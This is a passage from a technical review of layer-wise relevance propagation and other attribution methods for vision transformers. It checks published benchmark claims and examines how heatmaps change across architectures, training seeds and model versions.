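Nishankar and colleagues say that HiLRP has the highest mean and the smallest spread, and that it is the only method that never falls to the level of a random point (0.61). HiLRP does have the highest mean, but the other two claims are wrong. Its scores run from 0.70 to 0.98, a wider range than those of AttnLRP, SmoothGrad or LIME, and those three methods also stay above 0.61.

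The paper discusses Swin-B, PVT v2, EfficientViT-B2 and MobileViT v2 together. Its claim about spread fails on these four backbones too, because HiLRP's scores vary by 0.12 and LIME's by 0.04. The paper also overstates HiLRP's lead. It gives HiLRP's mean as 0.943 and the next best as 0.861, but AttnLRP's four scores in the same table average 0.915.

According to the paper, MobileViT v2 is also the only backbone on which HiLRP ranks last, with a score of 0.86, but GradientSHAP, a gradient method, did slightly worse there, at 0.83. HiLRP's lowest score is on ViT-B, where eight of the other 14 methods beat it.

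HiLRP beats AttnLRP on five of the eight transformers and loses on three. Its average lead of 0.035 is modest for a test on 100 images, but the gaps of 0.18 on PVT v2 and 0.12 on EfficientViT-B1 are too large for sampling error to explain easily. AttnLRP, the older method, scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on four of these networks even though its relevance summed to zero. It may therefore be a better fallback than its relevance totals suggest for someone who only wants to locate the evidence.

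HiLRP ran on every model its developers tried, which is useful in itself. These included CrossViT, which processes patches of two sizes in separate branches and lets each branch attend to the other. HiLRP needed no new attention rule for CrossViT and scored 0.98 in the pointing game, but its developers report no other method's score on that model.

### The same setting on different networks

LRP's settings also transfer unevenly between architectures. Nishankar and colleagues varied γ, the extra weight given to positive contributions, on three backbones and recorded the pointing score.

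| Backbone | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PVT v2 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Raising γ from zero to a moderate value takes LRP maps on Swin-B from near the chance floor to an almost perfect score. The same change on EfficientViT-B2 lowers the score slightly. An experimenter who tuned LRP only on EfficientViT could reasonably set γ to zero and then get poor maps from Swin.

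The effect of the attention rule also depends on the architecture. Replacing constant attention weights with AttnLRP's Taylor rule raised HiLRP's pointing score from 0.70 to 0.90 on ViT-B but barely changed it on Swin-B (0.955 to 0.950). Nishankar and colleagues kept the constant weights everywhere because they wanted total relevance to be conserved, so the low ViT-B score partly results from using one rule on every network.

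These results make it hard to describe LRP's reliability on an architecture without specifying the rules used. Comparing networks under one fixed set of rules also compares how well those rules suit each network. Tuning the rules separately for each network would instead measure how reliable LRP is when adapted to that network, and would require testing on images not used for tuning.

### Why does Grad-CAM fail on EfficientViT?

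Grad-CAM's drop on EfficientViT matters here because HiLRP's strongest localization result is its lead on that network. The two papers explain the drop differently.

EfficientViT has a final spatial feature map, so the HiLRP paper's claim that the network's linear attention leaves none for Grad-CAM to use is wrong as stated. In the August paper, Nishankar and colleagues had checked the network and found a map of 7 by 7 cells, the same size as Swin's and PVT v2's. *EfficientViT* (2022), which first described the network, also says that its last three stages output a pyramid of feature maps, which it feeds to the layers that make the prediction. Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 is further evidence, because the method needs such a map to produce a score.

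In the August paper, Nishankar and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the contents of the map. They suggest that linear attention makes locations too similar by letting each one draw on the whole image. They measured the feature energy in each cell and divided the standard deviation across cells by the mean. Averaged over 20 images, the result was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin, so EfficientViT's features vary about half as much from place to place.

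This could make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong region. Suppose the weighted sum of features is 8 on the object and 2 elsewhere. Irrelevant variation of 1 in either direction leaves the peak on the object. If the values are 5.2 and 4.8, the same variation can put the peak anywhere. The final map may still look sharp, because Grad-CAM removes negative values and the display rescales what remains. The benchmark's sparseness scores are consistent with this, as Grad-CAM's maps are more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 (0.75) than on Swin-B (0.46) or PVT v2 (0.34). The HiLRP paper, however, describes an EfficientViT example as nearly uniform.

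This explanation is still a hypothesis. ViT-B/16 and PVT v2 also let each patch use information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and 0.84 on them, so this alone cannot be the cause. Results from two networks and 20 images can show at most an association. Nishankar and colleagues did not try Grad-CAM on other layers of EfficientViT, so the problem could also be in the layers between the final map and the class score. A direct test would compare two networks that are trained in the same way and are identical except that one uses linear attention and the other uses softmax attention.

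Grad-CAM's weakness is not clearly confined to linear attention. On the VOC photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.582 on EfficientViT and 0.621 on PVT v2, which uses softmax attention, while HiLRP scored 0.820 and 0.865. Nishankar and colleagues present the VOC result as a second demonstration of Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT, but the gap between the two methods was just as large on PVT v2.

The class-sensitivity test gives better evidence of a specific problem on EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM's maps barely respond to the choice of class and so cannot explain a class score. The average correlation between the maps for the predicted and the least likely class was −0.34 on Swin-B and −0.38 on PVT v2, but +0.14 on EfficientViT-B2. On EfficientViT-B2, the map for the least likely class was also slightly stronger inside the object than the map for the predicted class.

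### Is HiLRP right where Grad-CAM is wrong?

HiLRP's maps on EfficientViT-B2 peak on the object and agree moderately with Shapley values, but they do less well on deletion and insertion tests. Nishankar and colleagues ran both tests on 100 images and included two random maps as controls, one coarse (14 by 14 cells) and one with a separate value for each pixel. The table also gives the difference between the deletion and insertion scores.

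| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP, Swin-B | 0.286 | 0.580 | 0.294 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 0.335 | 0.566 | 0.231 |
| HiLRP, PVT v2 | 0.199 | 0.566 | 0.367 |
| Grad-CAM, PVT v2 | 0.318 | 0.586 | 0.268 |
| HiLRP, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.275 | 0.330 | 0.055 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.568 | 0.637 | 0.069 |
| Coarse random, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.451 | 0.464 | 0.013 |
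| Fine random, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.398 | 0.392 | −0.006 |

On Swin-B and PVT v2, HiLRP has a larger difference than Grad-CAM, consistent with the other tests. On EfficientViT-B2, each method does better than the random maps on one test and worse on the other. Restoring the pixels HiLRP ranks highest recovers less of the prediction than restoring random pixels, and deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest reduces the prediction less than deleting random ones.

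The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. HiLRP marks scattered pixels on this network. Removing them damages the whole picture, while restoring them yields only specks. Grad-CAM marks a connected region, so removing it leaves the rest of the picture intact, and restoring it gives the network something recognizable. The random maps differ in the same way but by less, with the fine map scoring lower than the coarse one on both tests. Taking the difference between the two test scores should cancel some of this effect, and by that measure HiLRP and Grad-CAM score nearly the same, both only slightly above random.

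Another test kept only the top 20% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, where a smaller fall is better. The probability fell by 88.5% with HiLRP's pixels and 61.5% with Grad-CAM's, so the test again favoured Grad-CAM's connected region. Nishankar and colleagues take these results as a reason not to rely on perturbation tests, since three other kinds of evidence count against Grad-CAM on EfficientViT. That reasoning is fair for Grad-CAM, but the results also weaken the case for HiLRP. Apart from its headline pointing score of 0.97, which comes from EfficientViT, HiLRP has less support on that network than on Swin or PVT, and its class-sensitivity signal was also weakest there.

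### Small changes to the image

Some architectures can also produce steadier explanations than others. The August benchmark measured this with Max-Sensitivity, using three slightly altered copies of each photograph. Lower scores mean steadier explanations.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | – | 0.090 | – | – | – |
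| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.220 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.254 | 0.299 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.926 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 | 0.182 | 1.700 |
| Input times gradient | 0.905 | 3.291 | 1.390 | 1.035 | 1.061 |

AttnLRP is the fourth steadiest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. Without special rules, LRP reduces to input times gradient. AttnLRP's score is less than a third of that method's, so its rules seem to remove much of the gradient's instability.

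Attention rollout is ten times steadier than AttnLRP, largely because its maps are nearly flat, but its pointing score is 0.64, close to chance. RISE also gains steadiness this way, since its maps are averages over many random masks and are the most diffuse in the benchmark.

It is unknown how well AttnLRP's stability on ViT-B/16 would carry over to other backbones. ViT-B/16 is unusual because input times gradient is more than twice as unstable on it as on any other backbone. AttnLRP could be more stable on the others because their gradients are more stable, or it could lose its advantage on those for which it lacks propagation rules.

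The averages may also be unreliable. Nishankar and colleagues reran the class-activation methods on 100 images with a simpler implementation, and Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27. This drop is nearly as large as the biggest difference between networks in Grad-CAM's row of the table. For Grad-CAM++ on the same network, the median was about 2, the mean was 18 and the worst image scored 523. Nishankar and colleagues attribute these extremes to a denominator that can come close to zero, the same kind of fault that the basic LRP rule has when contributions nearly cancel.

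### Shifted images

To test HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues shifted images instead of adding noise, and checked whether the map moves with the image when the network's computation does. On a small idealized network whose computation moves exactly with the image, HiLRP's maps shifted correctly to within one part in 10⁸.

Swin processes a shifted image slightly differently from the original unless the image moves by its full width. Its first grid has patches 4 pixels wide, grouped into windows 7 patches wide, so a shift of 28 pixels moves the image by exactly one window. Swin then merges patches in pairs, which makes the same shift 3.5 patches on the second grid. Shifting by two windows fixes the second grid but leaves a shift of 3.5 patches on the third.

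On a pretrained Swin-T, shifting the input by whole windows changed the network's internal values by about 7%. HiLRP's maps after these shifts had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the original maps, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The correlation was lower for shifts that changed the network's computation more. A good map should behave this way, because some of the difference comes from the network itself.

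The test is good evidence that HiLRP is steadier than a plain gradient on Swin, but a plain gradient is among the noisiest maps available. SmoothGrad or AttnLRP would have been a stronger baseline. The test also covers only one backbone, so it doesn't show whether HiLRP is equally steady on PVT or EfficientViT.

### Results from other teams

Other researchers have rarely run LRP on more than one transformer design. In *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) applied a single new rule to both convolutional networks and a transformer. They designed it to correct a fault in the α1β0 rule, which counts only positive contributions.

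Vukadin and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to one neuron, and −5 and 6 to the other, so both neurons output 1. The α1β0 rule credits the two inputs equally, because each is the only positive contributor to one neuron. They argue that the second input deserves more credit, because the absolute contributions to its neuron total 11, compared with 3 for the other neuron. Their rule takes this total into account. They report that it clearly improved on existing methods for VGG, ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, with images from ImageNet and VOC, though they measured this partly with a combined score they designed. The result shows that one LRP rule can serve both convolutional networks and transformers, but not that it suits hierarchical transformers, because ViT-Base was the only transformer tested.

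Buratti and colleagues, who developed GradSkip, come closer. They ran three LRP variants on ViT-Base, DeiT-Base and SegFormer, a hierarchical transformer that labels every pixel of a scene. For SegFormer, they compared the most relevant part of each map with the labelled region, measuring pixel accuracy (the share of pixels that matched) and overlap.

| Method | ViT-Base, pointing | DeiT-Base, pointing | SegFormer, pixel accuracy | SegFormer, overlap |
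|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.868 | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.371 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.768 | 0.748 | 0.512 | 0.147 |
| PA-LRP | 0.614 | 0.633 | 0.516 | 0.175 |
| CP-LRP | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.443 | 0.118 |
| AttnLRP | 0.484 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.163 |

The pointing scores for AttnLRP are far below those reported by Nishankar and colleagues, so only the rankings within each study can be compared. PA-LRP scores best of the three LRP variants on every measure, including those for SegFormer. This is the best independent sign that an improvement to LRP can carry over from isotropic to hierarchical transformers. CP-LRP's lead over AttnLRP is less certain because AttnLRP scores higher on overlap.

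The study's rankings of all 11 methods on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have a correlation of 0.97. For the 15 methods in the HiLRP paper, the correlation between the same two architectures is 0.80. Rankings seem to transfer well between networks of the same design. Between ViT-Base and SegFormer, the correlation is 0.85 with pixel accuracy but 0.20 with overlap. The network and the maps are the same in both cases, so whether the ranking appears to transfer depends on the measure. The task also changed along with the architecture. Without a random baseline on SegFormer, it is hard to judge how poor AttnLRP's scores are.

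### What changes along with the architecture

In all of these comparisons, the models differ in more than architecture. The backbones in the August benchmark range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and size. This matters because Grad-CAM scores 0.70 on the smaller of the two EfficientViTs and 0.55 on the larger, though both use the same kind of attention. The maps can also explain different classes, because each is computed for its own network's prediction, which might be "koala" for Swin and "wombat" for PVT on the same photograph.

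The wrong input format can be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. MobileViT takes raw colour values between 0 and 1. The HiLRP paper warns that giving such a network colours standardized for ImageNet reduces its accuracy to nearly zero and produces maps that look like a failure of the attribution method.

Training may matter as much as any of these. The HiLRP paper suggests that HiLRP scores only 0.70 on ViT-B because global attention spreads relevance over the whole image, whereas hierarchical designs keep it local. But HiLRP scores 0.90 on DeiT-B, which has the same size and layout as ViT-B, including global attention, and differs mainly in its training. A gap that large on 100 images is unlikely to be chance.

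## Comparisons across trained versions of a model

The gap between HiLRP's scores on ViT-B and DeiT-B suggests that training can change a relevance map considerably even when the architecture stays the same. A direct test compares maps of the same photograph from models with the same architecture but different weights. Unlike a network with randomized weights, a retrained network still works, so its map may differ because it uses different evidence in the image or because the mapping method is erratic. Most such experiments used gradient or class-activation maps on convolutional networks, so they are only indirect evidence about LRP on transformers.

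### New seeds and slightly different data

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, twice on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. They compared five kinds of map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores regions instead of pixels. The two networks' maps differed considerably with every method. They also compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121, another convolutional design. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across the two designs, and the two smoothed gradient methods' maps were the least. Coarse maps have an advantage here because large blobs overlap more easily than sets of specks.

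A longer study from the same project, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), added X-rays of collapsed lungs and two benchmarks for similarity. The lower benchmark was an SSIM of 0.5, and the higher one came from networks that mark the disease directly, U-Net with outlines and RetinaNet with boxes. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, report that most methods failed the project's tests. The higher benchmark is strict because two classifiers can both diagnose correctly while relying on different parts of the diseased area.

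Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, used far more networks. For each of two image datasets, they trained 200 networks with different random seeds and another 200, each with one image left out of its training set. They compared gradient maps of the same test image between networks and, as a baseline, maps of different images within one network. The table gives the average SSIM.

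| Dataset | What varied in training | Different images, same network | Same image, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Random seed | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | One training image | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Colon tissue | Random seed | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Colon tissue | One training image | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Retraining barely changed the maps of the colon images. On Fashion-MNIST, however, a network's map of a shoe was more similar to its maps of other garments than to another network's map of the same shoe. Without this same-network baseline, an SSIM of 0.62 would look like moderate agreement. The baseline was 0.50 for one set of Fashion-MNIST networks and 0.78 for the other, so experimenters should measure it separately for each set.

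Similar accuracy doesn't rule out differences between the maps of two trained versions. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. For example, suppose two classifiers each label an input "swan" when their score is positive. The first classifier's score is x₁. The second's is x₂ + 10 when x₁ is positive and x₂ − 10 when x₁ is negative, where x₂ is always between −1 and 1. The two scores always have the same sign, so the labels always agree. But away from the boundary at x₁ = 0, the first score responds only to small changes in x₁ and the second only to small changes in x₂. Both gradient maps are correct because they explain the scores, not the labels. LRP also explains a score, so identical labels don't guarantee similar LRP maps either.

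*Agree to Disagree* (2021) also reports distinct explanations from deep networks with identical architectures. Ye and Farnia describe a 2023 experiment by Woerl and colleagues in which networks with different starting weights produced distinct maps. Woerl and colleagues addressed this by averaging over many trained networks, which takes a lot of computation. Black and colleagues found that averaging maps over an ensemble roughly doubled their agreement on key measures. However, an averaged map explains the ensemble and may not describe any single network in it. If half of the networks rely on a bird's beak and half on its tail, the average highlights both.

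None of these experiments used LRP, and the networks in the X-ray studies were convolutional. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that vision transformer classifiers differing only in their training seed had very different explanation patterns. It studies patch decoding, which derives explanations from a transformer's individual patch tokens, and sorts the results into aligned, inverted and unexplainable patterns. In one setup for contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples, three seeds produced all three patterns. This is some evidence that retraining can change how a network represents an image, and not only the map that an attribution method produces.

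Achara and colleagues ran OSCAR, their test for shortcuts, on AttnLRP maps from a vision transformer retrained with 100 seeds, and they report stable results. OSCAR combines its region rankings over the whole test set, so noise in single maps largely averages out. They started each network from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made the trained models more alike than training from scratch would have. The result supports using AttnLRP to find out which regions a model relies on across a dataset, but it doesn't establish that models trained with two different seeds would give similar maps of one patient's X-ray.

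Among convolutional networks, OSCAR's correlations varied less between seeds with LRP than with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but more on MobileNetV3.

### Different training data or recipes

Ye and Farnia compared maps after larger changes. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and took two more, trained with different recipes, from the TorchVision software library. They also compared checkpoints of different architectures, including Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. They measured similarity by SSIM and by the overlap between the 500 highest pixels of each map (the number of shared pixels divided by the number in at least one set), averaged over 512 images.

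| Pair of networks | Gradient, SSIM | Gradient, overlap | Integrated Gradients, SSIM | Integrated Gradients, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate data | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different recipes | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.259 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.249 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.172 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.208 | 0.041 |
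| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.268 | 0.053 |

An overlap of 0.061 means the two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels. Two random sets of 500 pixels would share about 5, an overlap of 0.005, so the agreement is poor but well above chance.

The pair of networks trained with different recipes had an SSIM of 0.150, only slightly lower than the 0.163 for the pair trained on separate data. This suggests that most of the disagreement between the first pair would have appeared without any change of recipe. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each network in the separate-data pair saw only half a million images.

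The gradient maps of Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, have a higher SSIM than those of two ResNet-50s but overlap less. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T both start by dividing the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which may give their gradients a common texture that raises their SSIM. The experiment compares Swin only with other architectures, so it doesn't show how much two versions of Swin would differ.

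Grad-CAM reached an SSIM of 0.872 on separate data and 0.729 on different recipes, but its overlaps were only 0.110 and 0.070. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to Grad-CAM's block-like maps. They also drew each map as a coloured layer over the photograph, and their SSIM settings cover colour images, so they may have scored these overlays. In that case, both images contained the same photograph, which would raise the SSIM whatever the maps looked like.

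The result closest to basic LRP is for input times gradient. On the separate-data pair, input times gradient had an SSIM of 0.264 and an overlap of 0.092, compared with 0.163 and 0.061 for the plain gradient. Some of that gain probably comes from multiplying both gradients by the same pixel values.

Ye and Farnia mainly study SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. For networks trained on separate data, this raised the overlap between their gradient maps from 0.061 to 0.122. They also prove an upper bound on how much a map depends on any single training example, and the bound falls as the noise increases. However, smoothing moves the map away from the original, by an amount whose upper bound grows in proportion to the noise. They advise choosing the noise level according to the map's purpose. Someone debugging a network's mistake needs that network's own map,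 while a scientist studying a disease wants a pattern that persists after retraining.

The gamma rule may involve a similar trade-off. It suppresses noise in LRP maps, so a larger γ could make two checkpoints' maps agree better without making either more faithful. A comparison of LRP maps across checkpoints should therefore report how agreement varies with γ.

### Different pretraining objectives

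The six ViT-B checkpoints whose relevance totals differed so widely also produced different maps of the same 30 images, as Nishankar and colleagues report in the first version of the HiLRP paper. The score they explained was the similarity between a network's outputs for a photograph x and its mirror image x′:

s = cos( g(x), g(x′) )

where g(x) is the network's output vector and the cosine equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the average score and the pointing score for each checkpoint.

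| Pretraining | Average similarity s | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.972 | 0.60 |
| DINO | 0.993 | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 with register tokens | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| MAE | 0.999 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.40 |

The rank correlation between two checkpoints' maps averaged 0.36. MAE's correlations with the other five checkpoints were between 0.19 and 0.32. The remaining ten pairs must therefore average between 0.38 and 0.45, so MAE alone doesn't explain the low agreement.

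Two networks trained with the same objective but different seeds would not produce identical maps, so 1.0 is the wrong reference point for the correlation of 0.36. Nishankar and colleagues use 1.0 because they would expect that value if the pretraining objective made no difference. Their experiment includes no pair of networks that differ only in seed. The closest pair is DINOv2 with and without register tokens, a fairly small change to the same model, which Nishankar and colleagues call mild. Even so, those maps correlated at only 0.50, which is most of the way from 1.0 down to 0.36.

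They also write that the training objective, not the architecture, determines the structure of explanations. Their experiment can't show which matters more, because it barely varies the architecture. The checkpoints also differ in training data.

MAE's maps may also have little to explain, because their target score barely varies between images. The score is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.999 means that it was close to 1 for almost every photograph. Class logits vary much more, and maps of them might agree better or worse than these.

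The pointing scores are weak evidence too. Each score of 0.97 is 29 hits out of 30, but always pointing at the centre of the image also scores 0.97 on ImageNet-S, the source of the benchmark's photographs. Nishankar and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory and don't claim that any map is correct, which seems right.

### Registers and new model generations

Register tokens are extra tokens, not tied to any image patch, where the network can store information about the whole image. Without them, large vision transformers tend to store this information in a few background patches, which then appear as bright specks in attention maps.

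Registers could affect an LRP map in two ways. If a background patch no longer carries information about the whole image, less relevance should pass back through it to its own pixels. A register also starts as a learned vector that belongs to no pixel, so relevance that reaches this vector drops out of the heatmap, much like relevance on a bias. This loss seems to have been small in DINOv2, where 0.29 of the score reached the pixels with registers and 0.27 without. The maps still changed (their correlation was 0.50), but Nishankar and colleagues didn't test whether the specks caused the change.

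The comparison also includes two generations of one model family, DINO and DINOv2. Both had the same pointing score, but the fraction of the model's output score that reached the pixels fell from 0.51 to 0.27. A user who monitored only localization would have missed the change. Some of the drop may come from the reduction in patch size from 16 to 14 pixels.

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, the next generation of the model, after it had been fine-tuned to recognize individual gorillas. They wanted to find which parts of a photograph led a simple classifier, trained on the network's internal activity, to judge a gorilla male or female. They started with the AttnLRP software but held the queries and keys constant, as CP-LRP does. They report that this conserved relevance substantially better on DINOv3 than AttnLRP's equal split,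 though they give no figure. Nishankar and colleagues preferred CP-LRP for the same reason, but Mehri and colleagues found larger conservation errors with CP-LRP on seven other isotropic transformers. The better rule may therefore change from one generation to the next.

Unlike the original ViT, DINOv3 also contains LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a token by a learned constant. Nolting and colleagues used no special propagation rule for LayerScale, which is sound because multiplication by a fixed number is linear.

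Nolting and colleagues first gave the network colours between 0 and 1, so a black pixel had the value 0 and could receive no relevance. The maps were uninformative because gorillas are dark and often stand against brighter backgrounds. They solved this by measuring each pixel's colour relative to the average colour of its image. When two model versions expect different input formats, a comparison should use the same reference colour for both. Otherwise, the maps may differ only because different pixels count as zero.

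No published study seems to have measured how LRP maps of a class score change between successive releases of a vision transformer. Nolting and colleagues worked only with DINOv3, and the DINO comparison explained a mirror-image score rather than a class score. It is therefore an open question whether an LRP setup validated on DINOv2 remains reliable on DINOv3.

### Fine-tuning and small changes to the weights

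Nolting and colleagues compared DINOv3's internal representations before and after fine-tuning, but not its heatmaps. In each layer of both versions, they found the direction in the network's activity that best separated male from female gorillas. The cosine between the two versions' directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last.

Fine-tuning changed the geometry of the representation more than it changed what the classifier could read from most layers. The cosine of 0.25 suggests that fine-tuning had largely replaced the original representation, but the classifier from one network worked well when applied directly to most layers of the other, with a decline near the output. A low correlation between two heatmaps could also overstate a change, so it needs a similar check on what the networks do.

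Training can also make maps steadier. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a training term that rewards consistent attributions under geometric changes to the image, such as mirroring. On ImageNet-100, the stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for ViT-L/16, while accuracy fell slightly. The paper measures stability within one network and doesn't compare one version's maps with another's. Still, a differently trained network of the same design gave steadier maps, so a map's instability can come partly from the network.

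Comparing a model with its quantized or pruned version is a cleaner test of the attribution method. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes weights that have little effect. If the compressed network's outputs stay almost the same on both whole and partly covered images, the network probably still uses the same evidence. A large change in its map would then be evidence that the method is unreliable.

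The basic LRP rule could fail such a test. In the earlier example of near-cancellation, contributions of 3 and −2.99 gave shares of 2,400 and −2,392. If rounding changes one weight by about 0.3%, so that the second contribution becomes −2.98, the sum grows from 0.01 to 0.02 and the shares shrink by about half, to 1,200 and −1,192. With γ = 0.25, the same rounding only changes the shares from about 39.5 and −31.5 to 39.0 and −31.0. LRP involves no randomness, so running it twice on one checkpoint gives the same map, but it can still exaggerate small differences between checkpoints.

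### Telling a changed model from an unstable method

An experimenter can test whether a new version changes the maps by training several networks of each version with different seeds. They can then compare how similar the maps are between versions with how similar they are between seeds of one version.

Suppose that maps of the same image have an average correlation of 0.50 between seeds of version A and 0.72 between seeds of version B. Call these r_AA and r_BB, and let r_AB be the average correlation between a network of version A and one of version B. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two within-version values gives

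adjusted agreement = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

The denominator here is √(0.50 × 0.72) = 0.60. If r_AB is 0.58, the adjusted agreement is 0.97, so changing the version affects the maps barely more than changing the seed. Someone with only one checkpoint of each version would have just the 0.58 and might wrongly attribute the disagreement to the new release. If r_AB is 0.30, the adjusted agreement is 0.50, so changing the version affects the maps much more than changing the seed.

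The experimenter also needs a baseline correlation between maps of different images, as in Black and colleagues' study. If the baseline is 0.10, a correlation of 0.58 for the same image indicates substantial agreement about that image. If the baseline is 0.55, most of the agreement comes from a fixed pattern, such as a bias towards the centre.

*AtomEx* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for a trained explainer of vision transformers. Across three seeds of the explainer, the regions it marked as evidence overlapped by an average of 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses, compared with 0.16 and 0.17 for different images. The explained network appears to have stayed the same, so the remaining disagreement would come from the explainer. For LRP, an experimenter could get a similar measure by adding tiny amounts of noise to the weights of one checkpoint.

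The number of trained networks limits the strength of the evidence, however many photographs the experimenter uses. A permutation test shuffles the version labels among the networks and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With three networks of each version, the six can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four of each, there are 35 possible splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

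A low correlation between maps from different seeds remains ambiguous, because the networks may have learned to use different evidence. Covering parts of the image can help determine whether they did. Suppose two networks each produce a logit of 10 for an image of a swan, and one network's map attributes 5 of it to the head while the other's attributes 1. If covering the head lowers the first logit by 5 and the second by 1, the networks differ and the maps reflect it. If both logits fall by 5, the second map has probably understated the head's contribution. The experimenter should also cover the head together with other parts, since the logit may fall only slightly when the head alone is covered if the network can also use the body.

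Achara and colleagues came close to this design by changing the training data in known steps. In their most biased set of 10,000 face photographs, only 50 contradicted the association between hair colour and gender. They raised the share of such photographs to as much as 40% and retrained. As that share rose, OSCAR's correlation between the suspect network and the gender predictor fell from strongly positive to negative. They report similar patterns, and the stability over 100 seeds, with AttnLRP on a vision transformer. These results suggest that AttnLRP can detect a real change in what a model has learned despite retraining noise, at least when one combines the maps of many aligned images.

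The full design is hard to apply to large public models, because developers usually release one checkpoint of each size and an outside researcher can't retrain DINOv2 and DINOv3 several times from scratch. It takes less compute to fine-tune each release on the same task with several seeds and use the agreement among those copies as the baseline. But all copies of a release would share one pretraining run, so they would probably agree more than independently trained networks, and the test would overstate the difference between the releases.

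## Why published scores for the same method differ

Comparing heatmaps between model versions only works if the method stays the same, and methods with the same name can differ. Published pointing scores for AttnLRP on the base-size ViT include 0.48, 0.78 and 0.83. Buratti and colleagues, a separate team with its own test setup, reported the 0.48. The other two scores are from the August and September 2026 papers by Nishankar and colleagues. Those papers use the same software and mostly the same backbones, so some of the differences between them can be traced.

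### The August and September scores

The two papers have 90 pointing scores in common, covering 13 methods and eight backbones. Eighty-two are identical to two decimals, and the table lists the other eight.

| Method | Backbone | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GradientSHAP | ViT-B/16 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GradientSHAP | Swin-B | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GradientSHAP | PVT v2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
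| GradientSHAP | MaxViT-S | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GradientSHAP | MobileViT v2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| GradientSHAP | EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | EfficientViT-B2 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The 82 matches are more surprising than the eight differences, because Nishankar and colleagues reported using 1,000 images in August but only 100 in September. If a method hits the object 80% of the time, its score on 100 of the images will typically differ by about 0.03 from its score on all 1,000, so the two scores should agree to two decimals only about one time in ten. Since 82 of the 90 scores match, they almost certainly come from the same runs, and at least one paper gives the wrong number of images for them.

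Most of the pointing scores for PVT v2, MaxViT, MobileViT v2 and the two EfficientViTs also probably come from 50 images, rather than 100 or 1,000. With 50 images, every score is a multiple of 0.02. For the ten methods other than GradientSHAP, 49 of the 50 scores on these models are even hundredths, whereas about half should be odd with 100 or 1,000 images. If so, the margin of error is about 0.08 for a score near 0.90, compared with 0.02 for 1,000 images.

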